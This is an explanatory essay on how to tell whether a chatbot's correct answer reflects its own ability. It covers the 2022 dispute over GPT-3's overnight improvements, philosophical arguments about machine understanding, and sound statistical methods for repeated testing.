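# How to tell whether a chatbot's correct answer to a trick question is its own

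## The 2022 dispute over GPT-3 and the possible sources of a correct answer

A trick question is easy for most people, but its author has written it so that the most familiar-looking answer is wrong. Researchers, journalists and sceptics put such questions to chatbots, programs that reply to typed text in ordinary language, to learn whether they can cope with something new to them. A correct reply does not settle this, because the same reply could come from a general ability to handle questions of that kind, a copy of the question in the program's training text, a web search, a repair the developer made after an earlier failure, or a person typing the answer.

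In the spring of 2022, these possibilities were the subject of a public dispute about GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College who writes critically about AI, accused OpenAI of having people correct GPT-3's answers overnight. He had withdrawn the charge by 2 April.

### Smith's questions

At the start of 2022 Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. The first answer was that there was nothing to worry about, because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". The second was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" The third answer was no, and the fourth was yes. He also asked why how often Donald Trump tweets the word "great" correlates with the high temperature in Pyongyang three days later. There is nothing to explain, but GPT-3 gave explanations, including one about the prices of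 corn and krill.

Smith tried again in March, after a student sent him OpenAI's description of a newer version of GPT-3. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labelers, to help train that version. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*, Smith inferred that "OpenAI evidently employs 40 humans to clean up GPT-3's answers manually." On 18 March he asked about the stairs twice and got the same advice against it both times. GPT-3 now answered the Pyongyang question every time by saying that there is no known reason for the correlation.

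GPT-3 also did better on two older prompts by the AI researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus. In one, a dining table is too wide for the living-room doorway. GPT-3 had previously suggested sawing the door in half, but now it suggested serving dinner in the dining room. In the other, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3's earlier continuation had moved on to the founding of a cremation association, while the new one ended with the cigarette making the lemonade taste worse. Smith acknowledged that GPT-3 might have trained on these questions, but he thought it more likely that "the human labelers hand-coded good answers".

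He then made up new questions, told one of his sons that the labelers would probably fix the failures soon, and asked again the next day.

| Smith's question | Answer on 18 March | Answer on 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Is it easier to catch a banana or an angry cat? | The banana, because it is smaller | The cat is more agile, so it is harder to catch |
| Is it easier to catch a box or an angry cat? | The box, because it is larger | The box, because it is stationary |
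| Does grape juice taste better if you add sour milk? | Not sure | No |
| Should a quarterback lie down before he throws a football? | No easy answer | No |
| Can I use random numbers to predict presidential elections? | No definitive answer | No |
| Should I use random numbers to give my students grades? | No definitive answer | No, grades should reflect performance |
| Should I start a campfire with a match or a bat? | No definitive answer | A match |

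On the two questions about the cat, GPT-3 had already picked the right object on 18 March, and only its reason improved later. On the other five, it first refused to commit to an answer and later gave a plain one.

On 19 March, Smith changed the wording slightly and asked whether it is better to use a box or a match to start a fire. GPT-3 again answered, "There is no definitive answer to this question." Smith took this as confirmation that a labeler had written in the match and the bat but not the box. A hand-written rule would produce this result, but so would an uneven ability that handles one wording and fails on the next. Smith reported no answer to the box question from the day before, so there is nothing to compare it with. He ended with the example of the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden in the cabinet.

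### The withdrawal and the rival explanations

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, brought the accusation to a wider audience on his blog. His original title credited GPT-3's success to "hiring an army of humans". Commenters objected, including a co-author of the original GPT-3 paper who had since left OpenAI. Katyanna Quach, a reporter for the technology site The Register, asked OpenAI about it, and a spokesperson told her: "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Smith then wrote, "I was mistaken." Gelman added a note and changed the title to one about "interesting questions involving the mix of humans and computer algorithms".

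Commenters had meanwhile explained some of the circumstantial evidence. When Smith began his retest, he found his account blocked, with the same message that every user saw after running out of free credit. He had joked that a paranoid person might see a motive. OpenAI's customers were also sending far too many questions for a staff of contractors to rewrite the replies. The Playground, the web page where Smith typed his questions, could show the probability GPT-3 had assigned to each word of a reply, and if people had been writing the replies, OpenAI would have had to fake those figures too.

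None of this told Smith why the answers had changed overnight. Commenters offered three explanations.

Some thought chance had fooled Smith. GPT-3 picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a bad answer one time and a good one the next. A commenter who submitted the campfire question several times got replies ranging from "A match." to the advice that either a match or a bat would do. Smith, who had complained about the randomness in January, objected that he had repeated the question about grades on both days, and the answer had changed only between the days, never within one. Another reader repeatedly got Smith's exact reply about grape juice and sour milk, even with the randomness set to its maximum. Chance probably explains some of what Smith saw, but it doesn't explain these repetitions well.

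A change of model fits the changed answers better. OpenAI was then offering two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. One commenter turned the randomness off and put Smith's questions to both. The older version's answers matched those of 18 March, and the newer version's matched those of 19 March. The older version also hedged more. According to *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post from the time, OpenAI had released new GPT-3 features on 15 March. OpenAI's announcement named text-davinci-002 as the latest version but was about a new ability to edit and insert text, so someone who only typed questions into the Playground had little reason to notice it. However, the release came three days before Smith's first test, and nobody has documented when the default on his screen changed or whether he changed a setting himself.

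The earlier improvement, between January and 18 March, may have a similar explanation. On 27 January, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT, the version the labelers had helped to train, was now the default for its customers. Fortune (2022) reported the switch the same day. Smith had submitted his January questions before the switch. He had also used a different page setup in January, so both the model and the setup may have changed between his tests.

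The third explanation was fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected examples. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out in the comments that fine-tuning can be cheap enough to run weekly or even daily, and that somebody might have read Smith's January article and tried his questions. Other commenters doubted that OpenAI was updating the model that often. Unlike chance, fine-tuning is compatible with the change of model, which explains why the answers changed on a particular night but not how the newer version came to be better. In *A skeptical eye on OpenAI and GPT-3*, clawsoon (2022), a reader who followed the dispute, concluded that Smith had been mistaken mostly about the timeline. On this view, people had corrected the model between the two releases instead of overnight, and if the training was narrow enough, the effect was much the same as writing the answers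 in by hand.

Later answers do not look like they came from a hand-written list. On 28 March, Smith asked again about grading students with random numbers, and GPT-3 was evasive again: there was "no one answer that fits all situations". If a correction had been stored, GPT-3 should have kept giving the corrected answer. In June, Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their prompts through text-davinci-002 for *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The model passed the two that Smith had borrowed, but its endings differed from the ones he had seen: the diners now turned the table sideways, and cigarette ash fell into the lemonade.

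Overall, Davis and Marcus graded 50% of the answers as successes, up from 45% in 2020, but the newer version got some questions wrong that the older one had got right. For example, when asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus also criticised another writer, Scott Alexander, for retesting only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, because such a test can detect improvement but not deterioration. The same objection applies to Smith's retests, which consisted of questions he had already seen answered poorly.

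The accusation persisted after it was withdrawn. In April, a second article on the site where Smith had published, Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* (2022), went further than he had. Its author asked GPT-3 whether an AI or humans were answering, got the reply that humans were, and took this for a confession. Later replies stated that a team of people chose among pre-written responses and adjusted them by hand. But replies in the same conversation also stated that the model was not human and that the team had lied to the author. The replies mostly agreed with whatever the last question had assumed. Smith himself continued to stress the human contribution, but in milder terms. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes him describing language models as very good at using their training text, "aided by human fine tuners".

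### LaMDA and the samples nobody could repeat

Smith could type his questions into the program he was criticising. His January article replied to *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022), an executive at Google, argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Agüera y Arcas's evidence included conversations with LaMDA, Google's own chatbot. In one, Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves the room, and Bob moves them under a sofa cushion. Asked where Alice will look first, LaMDA correctly named the drawer. When somebody tried the story on GPT-3, it answered that she would look under the sofa cushion.

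Gelman could not tell what explained the contrast. LaMDA might have been a much better program. Agüera y Arcas might have picked questions that suited it, or tuned it for them, and Smith might have looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail. In *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help* (2022), Gelman asked somebody at Google to put twelve questions to LaMDA three times each, eight from Agüera y Arcas and four from Smith, with no special training or editing, and to send him all 36 responses. Smith ran the Google questions through GPT-3 and got unimpressive answers. Gelman had already written to Agüera y Arcas twice and received no reply.

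Agüera y Arcas had said that his samples were not atypical, while conceding that LaMDA's responses were sometimes nonsensical. He did not say how many were nonsensical, so readers cannot judge how typical the samples were. Smith and his co-author Jeffrey Funk complained, in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2022), that Google "does not make LaMDA available for outsiders to test". It was also unclear which model the name referred to. A Google employee who answered Gelman's appeal explained that the company had a general language model and a version further trained on dialogue, that only the second was properly called LaMDA, and that he could not run either model for Gelman.

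### How a chatbot produces an answer

The dispute depended on how a chatbot's model works, which few of its readers had reason to know. A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Its developers trained it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet, by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each attempt, they adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training does not store a list of questions and answers, but the parameters can reproduce passages that occurred often in the training text, so a model may either return a memorised answer or put together a new one.

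After this training, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as many web pages do. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good replies. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote some example answers and ranked others. OpenAI reported that this stage used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, and said it unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released later in 2022, has buttons for rating replies, and Scientific American describes how users' ratings and the work of hired labelers shape its later answers. All of this human work changes the model's parameters before the next user asks a question, so it can improve an answer even if no person has seen the question.

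When a question does arrive, the model computes a score for every word that could come next. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one word, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the word after that. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If s(w) is the score of word w and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing w is

p(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T),

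where the sum runs over all the possible words v. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three openings are possible for the answer about the stairs: "No" with a score of 2, "Yes" with a score of 1 and "That" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.7, the Playground's default when Davis and Marcus ran their test, they are about 77%, 18% and 4%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks "No" practically every time. The first word matters a good deal, because everything after it has to continue a text that begins that way. A program that has drawn "Yes" is already on its way to the spiral stairs.

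The April "confession" has the same explanation. The model continues the whole conversation so far, and after a few lines in which humans claim to be answering, more such lines become the probable continuation. GPT-3 could not observe OpenAI's offices, so it could not report what was happening there.

The text that the model continues may also contain more than the user typed. Operators usually put a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user does not normally see, before the user's message. In the Playground, similar text was visible. The ready-made "Chat" example that Smith opened in January put an introduction before his questions, describing a conversation with an assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". A different introduction would have changed the probabilities of every word that followed. Many later chatbots can also search the web and add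 what they find to the text before they reply, but GPT-3 in the Playground could not.

The model is the trained network alone, and the system is the model plus its instructions, search, other tools, filters and any people involved. Smith was testing a system, and its model seems to have changed during his tests. A product name such as GPT-3 can cover many versions, and a developer can replace the default version without changing the name. Developers offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions, so that the model stays the same between tests.

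### Five sources of a correct answer

The five possibilities differ in when a stored answer, or a person, enters the process.

A correct answer comes from general ability when the model uses no stored answer to the question and produces its reply from regularities it learned from other material. People still contributed, by writing the training text and working as labelers, but they were writing about other things. If GPT-3 preferred a match to a bat because it had learned a great deal about matches, fires and bats, that was general ability, even if it took a lot of fine-tuning to draw it out.

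A correct answer can come from leaked training data, meaning that the question, its answer or a close copy of them was in the text the chatbot trained on before the test. This usually happens by accident, and researchers call it contamination. Critics help cause it when they publish a chatbot's failures. Marcus told the interviewer Coleman Hughes, in remarks reprinted by Econlib, that he thinks almost everything people write about such a system is in the training set. Dates can sometimes rule out a leak. OpenAI said in *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* that text-davinci-002 had trained on additional data as recent as June 2021. Davis and Marcus had published their prompts in August 2020, so a copy could have reached that version. Smith made up the banana and the angry cat in March 2022, too late to be in that data.

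A targeted fix is a change someone makes after learning that the system gets a particular question wrong, so that the next person who asks it gets a correct answer. They might fine-tune the model on that question, add a line to the hidden instructions, or write a rule that recognises the question and returns a set reply. There is no sharp line between this and ordinary fine-tuning. One of Gelman's readers compared the process to a child who gets an answer wrong, hears the right one from a parent, and gives it the next day; almost everything a child knows comes from other people, and nobody calls that trickery. Another replied that people want to know how GPT-3 does on questions that nobody has corrected. I think both are right about different uses of the answer, since a customer needs it to be correct while a tester needs to know how well the correction carries over to other questions.

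In retrieval, the system looks up text while answering, for example by web search, and adds it to the model's input. An answer found this way may be newer than the model's training, and may come from an article about the same failure the user is checking.

In live human answering, a person writes, chooses or edits the reply while the user waits. For example, another participant in the discussion that clawsoon started remembered an image-identification app that forwarded its users' pictures to paid workers.

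Much of the confusion in 2022 came from treating live human editing and the targeted fix as the same thing. Smith had accused OpenAI of repairing answers between one day and the next. Gelman's post turned this into a claim that freelancers checked and rewrote all the responses, and the April article turned it into a claim that a team of people was working live. OpenAI denied hiring anyone to edit generated answers, which addressed the later versions of the charge more directly than the first. Someone who saw a question fail and had time to act on it could make a targeted fix without editing answers live.

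## Decide what the answer is supposed to show

GPT-3 correctly recommended a match over a bat for starting a campfire, but Gary Smith doubted that it had worked this out itself. His doubt doesn't matter to a camper, because the advice is equally good whatever its source. Whether the source matters depends on what a correct answer is supposed to show, so a tester has to write that down before asking anything.

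The most modest claim is about the product, that this system answers this question. Researchers usually want to make a claim about ability, that the model can solve questions of this kind, including ones nobody has asked it yet. Others want to claim that the model understands what it is talking about. The table shows how the source of an answer affects the claims about the product and about ability.

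| Source of the correct answer | "This system answers this question" | "The model can solve questions of this kind" |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Holds | Supported |
| Leaked training data | Holds | Unsupported |
| Retrieval | Holds while the search keeps finding the text | Unsupported |
| Targeted fix | Holds until someone undoes the fix | Unsupported, unless the fix carries over to new questions |
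| Live human answering | Holds only for a service that includes the person | Unsupported |

A claim about a chatbot can be true even if its answer doesn't support it. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may know the subject well, but their result is no longer evidence of that. If something leaves the claim that the chatbot has a general ability unsupported, it also leaves the claim that the chatbot understands unsupported. Some philosophers would reject the claim of understanding even if general ability produced the answer.

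The tester also has to say which system the claim is about. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), recommend naming the system, what it supposedly understands and what "understanding" means in the claim before checking whether the evidence fits. They say the system could be the model alone, the model with its tools, or a model and a person counted as one unit. If staff edit a chatbot's replies, the model and staff together may be excellent at trick questions even though the model alone is poor at them.

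The phrase "questions of this kind" needs the same care. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that newer models had got some of his and Davis's old examples right, possibly because somebody had added them to the training data. He held that the general problems, such as physical reasoning and keeping track of objects, remained, and that these mattered rather than the particular strings of words. A claim about ability should indeed cover a general kind of problem, but kinds as broad as his make a claim of failure hard to refute. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day, but two determined people with unlimited attempts can find failures even in a system that rarely fails. Fixing the kind of question and the required success rate beforehand prevents a tester from changing either to suit the result.

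### What understanding might require

Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests language models, says there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a machine to understand something (*Does AI understand?*, Harvard Gazette, 2025). This disagreement matters to a tester because, on some views, no set of questions could show whether a machine understands.

The best-known of these views comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was criticising programs at Yale that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story left unstated. For example, if a customer storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, he presumably did not eat it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response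 to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because he is doing everything a computer does when it runs one.

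The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, scratch paper and stored symbols, does understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would now hold two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that he is reporting only on the English one. Searle thinks this assumes what it should prove, but his opponents reject his own step from "I don't understand" to "nothing in me understands". Asking more questions would not help either side, because Searle stipulates that every answer is correct.

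Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reach a similar conclusion from what language models train on. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and the training text contains only the forms. On their account, a model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, and readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any text in a language they know. They also note that when researchers carefully removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, it became clear that the models had been relying on those cues. That finding concerned the models of the time, and a later model might pass the cleaned-up tests, but no test score would affect the argument about form and meaning.

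Agüera y Arcas sees little point in debating whether a model merely manipulates symbols if no observation could count against that claim. He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke, and LaMDA said the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA said the violin. A rule that always picked the first object mentioned, or always the second, would have got one of these wrong. LaMDA had never handled a bottle or a violin, but the web has many descriptions of things breaking. He compares this with Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote about colours she knew only through language and association. He argues that nobody has explained how to tell real understanding from fake, and that until somebody does, people should drop the idea of fake understanding.

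### Defining a concept and then misusing it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a distinction that a tester can use. It starts from the reason exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, and people misunderstand haikus in only a limited number of ways. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

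"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a way of sorting every relevant string of text into valid or invalid. A keystone set is a smallest set of strings such that any human interpretation that is correct on the whole set is correct on every other relevant string too. A model has potemkin understanding if it is correct on a keystone set but wrong on some other string. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. An exam for people is safe to use on models if models misunderstand things only in the ways people do.

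As a first test of understanding, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept by judging whether an example was a true instance, producing an instance under set constraints, or editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with words that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

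| Task, after a correct definition | Potemkin rate, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The rates for generating and editing are the share of answers that were wrong. For classification, where random guessing gets half the answers right, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing scores 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

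They also checked whether the models were consistently mistaken or just inconsistent. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, the scores ran from 0.03 for o3-mini, a model OpenAI built for step-by-step reasoning, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. On another automated measure, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, o3-mini scored 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.46, so o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on the first measure but worse on the second.

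The study gives good reason not to assume that a model that defines a concept correctly can also use it. Its evidence for a contrast with people is weaker, because Mancoridis and colleagues argued from examples that a person who understood the concept would not make such mistakes, but reported no human score on the same tasks. Some of the tasks called for judgement, such as spotting psychological biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The seven models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, though the method is less dated. The researchers also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it used the concept correctly several times as well as defining it, but found that this made its later answers only modestly more reliable.

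### Block's table of stored replies

Searle's argument would apply even to a program that could answer questions about entirely new stories. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considered a machine whose every reply somebody wrote in advance, a narrower target that is closer to a tester's worry. He was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all.

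1. On the view he is attacking, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever.
2. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
3. A large and clever team could therefore, in principle, list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
4. A simple machine could use the list. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After the tester's reply, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
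5. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to whatever the tester types for an hour.
6. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". The cleverness in its replies is the team's.

It follows that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its replies.

Someone could object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" to include what goes on inside. Block replies with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Onlookers call him a genius until they learn his method, and then they stop calling him one without thinking that they have redefined the word. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's conclusion by locating the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner process.

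Block also compares his machine with a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end, but that person has to hear the questions. The team that wrote the machine's table never hears them, because its work ended before the conversation began. A tester can therefore look for a person's messages when a human is answering live, but will find none when the answer was stored.

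The table would be too large to build. Block puts the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at about 10^15, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair defence of his argument, but a tester is dealing with machines that exist.

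In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) tried to reconcile Block's objection with the strong intuition that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. In a summary of the argument, Shieber (2006) proposes accepting a statistical proof instead of a logical one, given weak assumptions about which machines could be built, and says the change makes no practical difference. A correct answer to a published question may come from a stored table, but correct answers to many newly written questions are hard to explain that way, since nobody could have stored them all.

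Chen and colleagues give a simple example with two programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP uses a table of real measurements. EQUATION multiplies half the acceleration due to gravity by the square of the time, ignoring air resistance. LOOK-UP gets 83% of a test right and EQUATION 76%, because the measurements include the effect of the air. A tester who relied on the score alone would wrongly conclude that LOOK-UP has the general method. The tester could tell them apart by asking about a time that is not in the table, which only EQUATION can answer.

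A real system need not rely only on stored conversations. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of them with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. ELIZA picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock reply. A hybrid will get some new questions right, so one correct answer to a new question is not enough to show that the answer is the chatbot's own.

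### Answers that someone taught

The reader who compared GPT-3 to a child corrected by a parent thought an answer could be the child's own even if someone else had supplied it. Block partly agrees. He writes that if engineers equip a machine to learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own despite what our parents did. But if the machine makes a pun that a programmer wrote for that exact conversation, he credits the programmer with the cleverness.

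The opposing view was that a question used in teaching no longer tests anything. One participant pointed out that children also repeat their parents' political opinions, and another replied that nobody takes this as proof that the children understand politics.

The corrected child does know that you light a fire with a match. But a child who understood the reason and a child who remembers only the words will give the same answer the next day, so asking again won't show which one understood. Another participant suggested asking a different question that draws on the same knowledge. They doubted that rewording the old question would be enough, because GPT-3 was already good at handling changes in wording.

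Somebody tried something like this with Smith's question about adding sour milk to grape juice. GPT-3 also answered no for sour cream in grape juice. For sour cream in wine, it answered that there was no definitive answer and some people might like it. Asked whether to add sour milk to grape juice to improve the taste, it replied that this was unnecessary but suggested it for anyone who enjoys sour milk. The experimenter took this as a sign that people had supplied the original answer. As with the match and the box, uneven ability would explain the pattern equally well, but the replies are evidence against GPT-3 having a firm grasp of what goes with grape juice.

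### How much one correct answer is worth

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Suppose that the tester is considering only two explanations: the model is able to solve questions of this kind, or it is not able but saw this question in training. The tester starts with some odds between them and updates the odds after each answer:

odds after = odds before × P(correct | able) / P(correct | saw the question)

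The fraction compares how probable a correct answer is under each explanation. Suppose an able model and a model previously exposed to the question would each answer correctly 95% of the time. The fraction is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a correct answer doesn't change the odds, and a sceptical tester should remain just as sceptical.

Now the tester writes a new variant. Suppose an able model passes it 90% of the time, and a model that only saw the original passes 30% of the time, by luck or because the old answer happens to fit. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is able by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and five independent passes multiply them by 3^5 = 243. After five passes, a tester who began with even odds is 99.6% sure the model is able, and one who began at 100 to 1 against is about 71% sure. An able model fails 10% of the time and the other fails 70%, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7 =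 1/7. Four passes and one failure multiply them by 81/7, or about 12.

These rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the model that saw the original passed 60% of the variants instead of 30%, each pass would be worth only 1.5 to 1, and five passes together less than 8 to 1. Variants that almost any model passes are therefore poor evidence, even in large numbers.

The multiplication also requires independence. Whichever explanation the tester assumes, passing one variant must not make passing the next more likely. If five copies of a question differ only in the names, a chatbot will probably pass all of them or fail all of them. In the extreme case, where the results always match, the five copies count as one variant, and five passes give a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 243 to 1.

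Even a little dependence between variants can weaken the evidence nearly as much. Suppose that one in ten of the models that saw the question also saw a web page with all five variants and their answers, and so always passes. The rest pass each variant independently 22% of the time, which keeps the overall pass rate at 30%. The chance that a model that saw the question passes all five is now about 10%, almost all of it from the models that saw the page. An able model passes all five 59% of the time (0.9^5), so five passes are about 6 times as likely from an able model. If the page listed every further variant as well, no run of passes of any length would be even 7 times as likely. For stronger evidence, the tester needs variants that a model could not answer from the same page or with the same shortcut.

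The calculation compares only the explanations the tester included. A person answering live would pass new variants about as often as an able model does, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations stays close to 1 no matter how many variants the tester writes.

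## Ask the same question many times under recorded conditions

To use Bayes' rule, a tester needs to know how often the model answers correctly, and one reply isn't enough to show that. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a correct answer could come from a model that is right nearly every time or from one that is right one time in five. To tell which, the tester asks the same question many times and keeps everything else the same.

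Even an average over many questions can vary widely between runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for the causes of faults, ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex three times on the same cases with the same model. Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% of them. A rival system scored between 66% and 71%, so someone who ran each system once could have concluded that either one was better.

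### Fixing the conditions

1. Choose a snapshot and write down its full, dated name.
2. Fix the settings: the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and, for a model that reasons before it answers, how much reasoning it may do.
3. Write a system prompt or leave it empty, and save the exact text.
4. Turn off web search, and also memory, the feature that carries details from a user's earlier chats into new ones.
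5. Decide on the number of attempts and the scoring rule.
6. Start a new conversation for each attempt.
7. Save every reply in full with its date and time, including refusals and error messages.

Asking each time in a new conversation keeps the attempts independent. In the same conversation, the model might repeat its first answer, or treat the repeated question as a sign that the answer was wrong.

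The temperature should match the setting that the claim is about. A hundred attempts at temperature zero will give nearly the same reply each time, so they are weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves at the setting its users get. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), a study that used models in place of human test subjects, is a good example of record-keeping. It ran the sampled models at a temperature of 0.7, sent each prompt as an independent chat turn, and kept the raw replies, the exact model versions and the random seed.

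A tester who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has to decide beforehand whether "drive, though a walk would be healthier" counts as correct, and how to score replies with no recognisable answer. The researchers in the reliance study kept such replies in their records but left them out when calculating rates. That is defensible, but it can change the result a good deal. If 100 attempts produce 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 evasions, the success rate is 60% with the evasions and 86% without them. Most of Smith's first-day failures were evasions.

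Testers with thousands of replies often have another model grade them, and its scores vary too. *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, had a model grade the same replies five times. Between 86% and 90% of the replies got the same score every time. The average scores hardly changed, because the differences cancelled out over 9,045 replies. With ten replies they might not, so a small test is better graded by a person who doesn't know which system or day each reply came from.

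### What an app hides

Most people use chatbots through a consumer app, where they can't carry out several of these steps. Developers also offer a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model and gives the tester more control.

| Condition | Typical consumer app | Typical developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A product name or a choice of modes | A named version, often a dated snapshot |
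| Temperature | Set by the operator, out of sight | Adjustable on many models |
| System prompt | The operator's, usually out of sight | The tester's own |
| Memory | Often on, with a switch | None unless the tester sends earlier messages |
| Search | May start by itself | Usually off unless the tester turns it on |
| Choice between models | May be automatic | The tester names the model in the request |

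A result from the developer interface applies to the model under the tester's settings. It may not hold for the app, which may have a long system prompt and extra filters. Someone making a claim about the app has to test the app itself. They can at least use a new account, switch off memory and search where the app allows it, and record the date of each reply.

Two ordinary features of apps, silent updates and routing, can look exactly like a targeted fix. In a silent update, the operator puts a newer model behind the same product name. In routing, the app sends some questions to a fast, cheap model and others to a slower, better one. Suppose the fast model gets a trick question right 30% of the time and the slow one 95%. On Monday the app sends 80% of such questions to the fast model, and users get a right answer 43% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95). On Tuesday, with more computing power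 to spare, the app sends the fast model only 20% of them, and the figure rises to 82% even though nobody has changed either model or read the question.

A snapshot helps separate these possibilities. If the app starts passing a question that the old snapshot still fails as often as before, the change came from a newer model or from what surrounds the model. The commenter who matched Smith's two days of answers to two versions of GPT-3 could do so because OpenAI still offered both under their own names. The tester has to trust that the developer is running the model it names, since proving that takes other methods.

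### How much ten attempts can show

Suppose that a chatbot answers a question correctly in 7 attempts out of 10. The natural estimate of its success rate is 70%, but a chatbot with a true rate of 50% would get 7 or more right 17% of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's formula works for small samples. If p̂ is the share of correct answers, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

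[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) )] / (1 + z²/n).

For 7 out of 10, this gives 0.644 ± 0.248, or about 40% to 89%. Intervals made this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Ten attempts therefore aren't enough to distinguish a chatbot that usually fails from one that nearly always succeeds. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%. Gelman wanted three repeats from LaMDA. If all three answers were correct, the interval would be 44% to 100%.

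*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated each of its data-science prompts about 100 times under the same conditions and found patterns of instability that single runs had missed. A hundred repeats is sensible for one important question, but a large set needs fewer repeats per question because the results are averaged across all of them.

The tester should decide beforehand how many times to ask, because someone who can stop at any point may stop when the result suits them and publish a genuine but misleading screenshot. A sceptic who keeps asking until the chatbot makes a mistake has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 attempts, even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. An enthusiast who stops at the first correct answer has an 89% chance of getting one within ten attempts from a chatbot that is right only 20% of the time.

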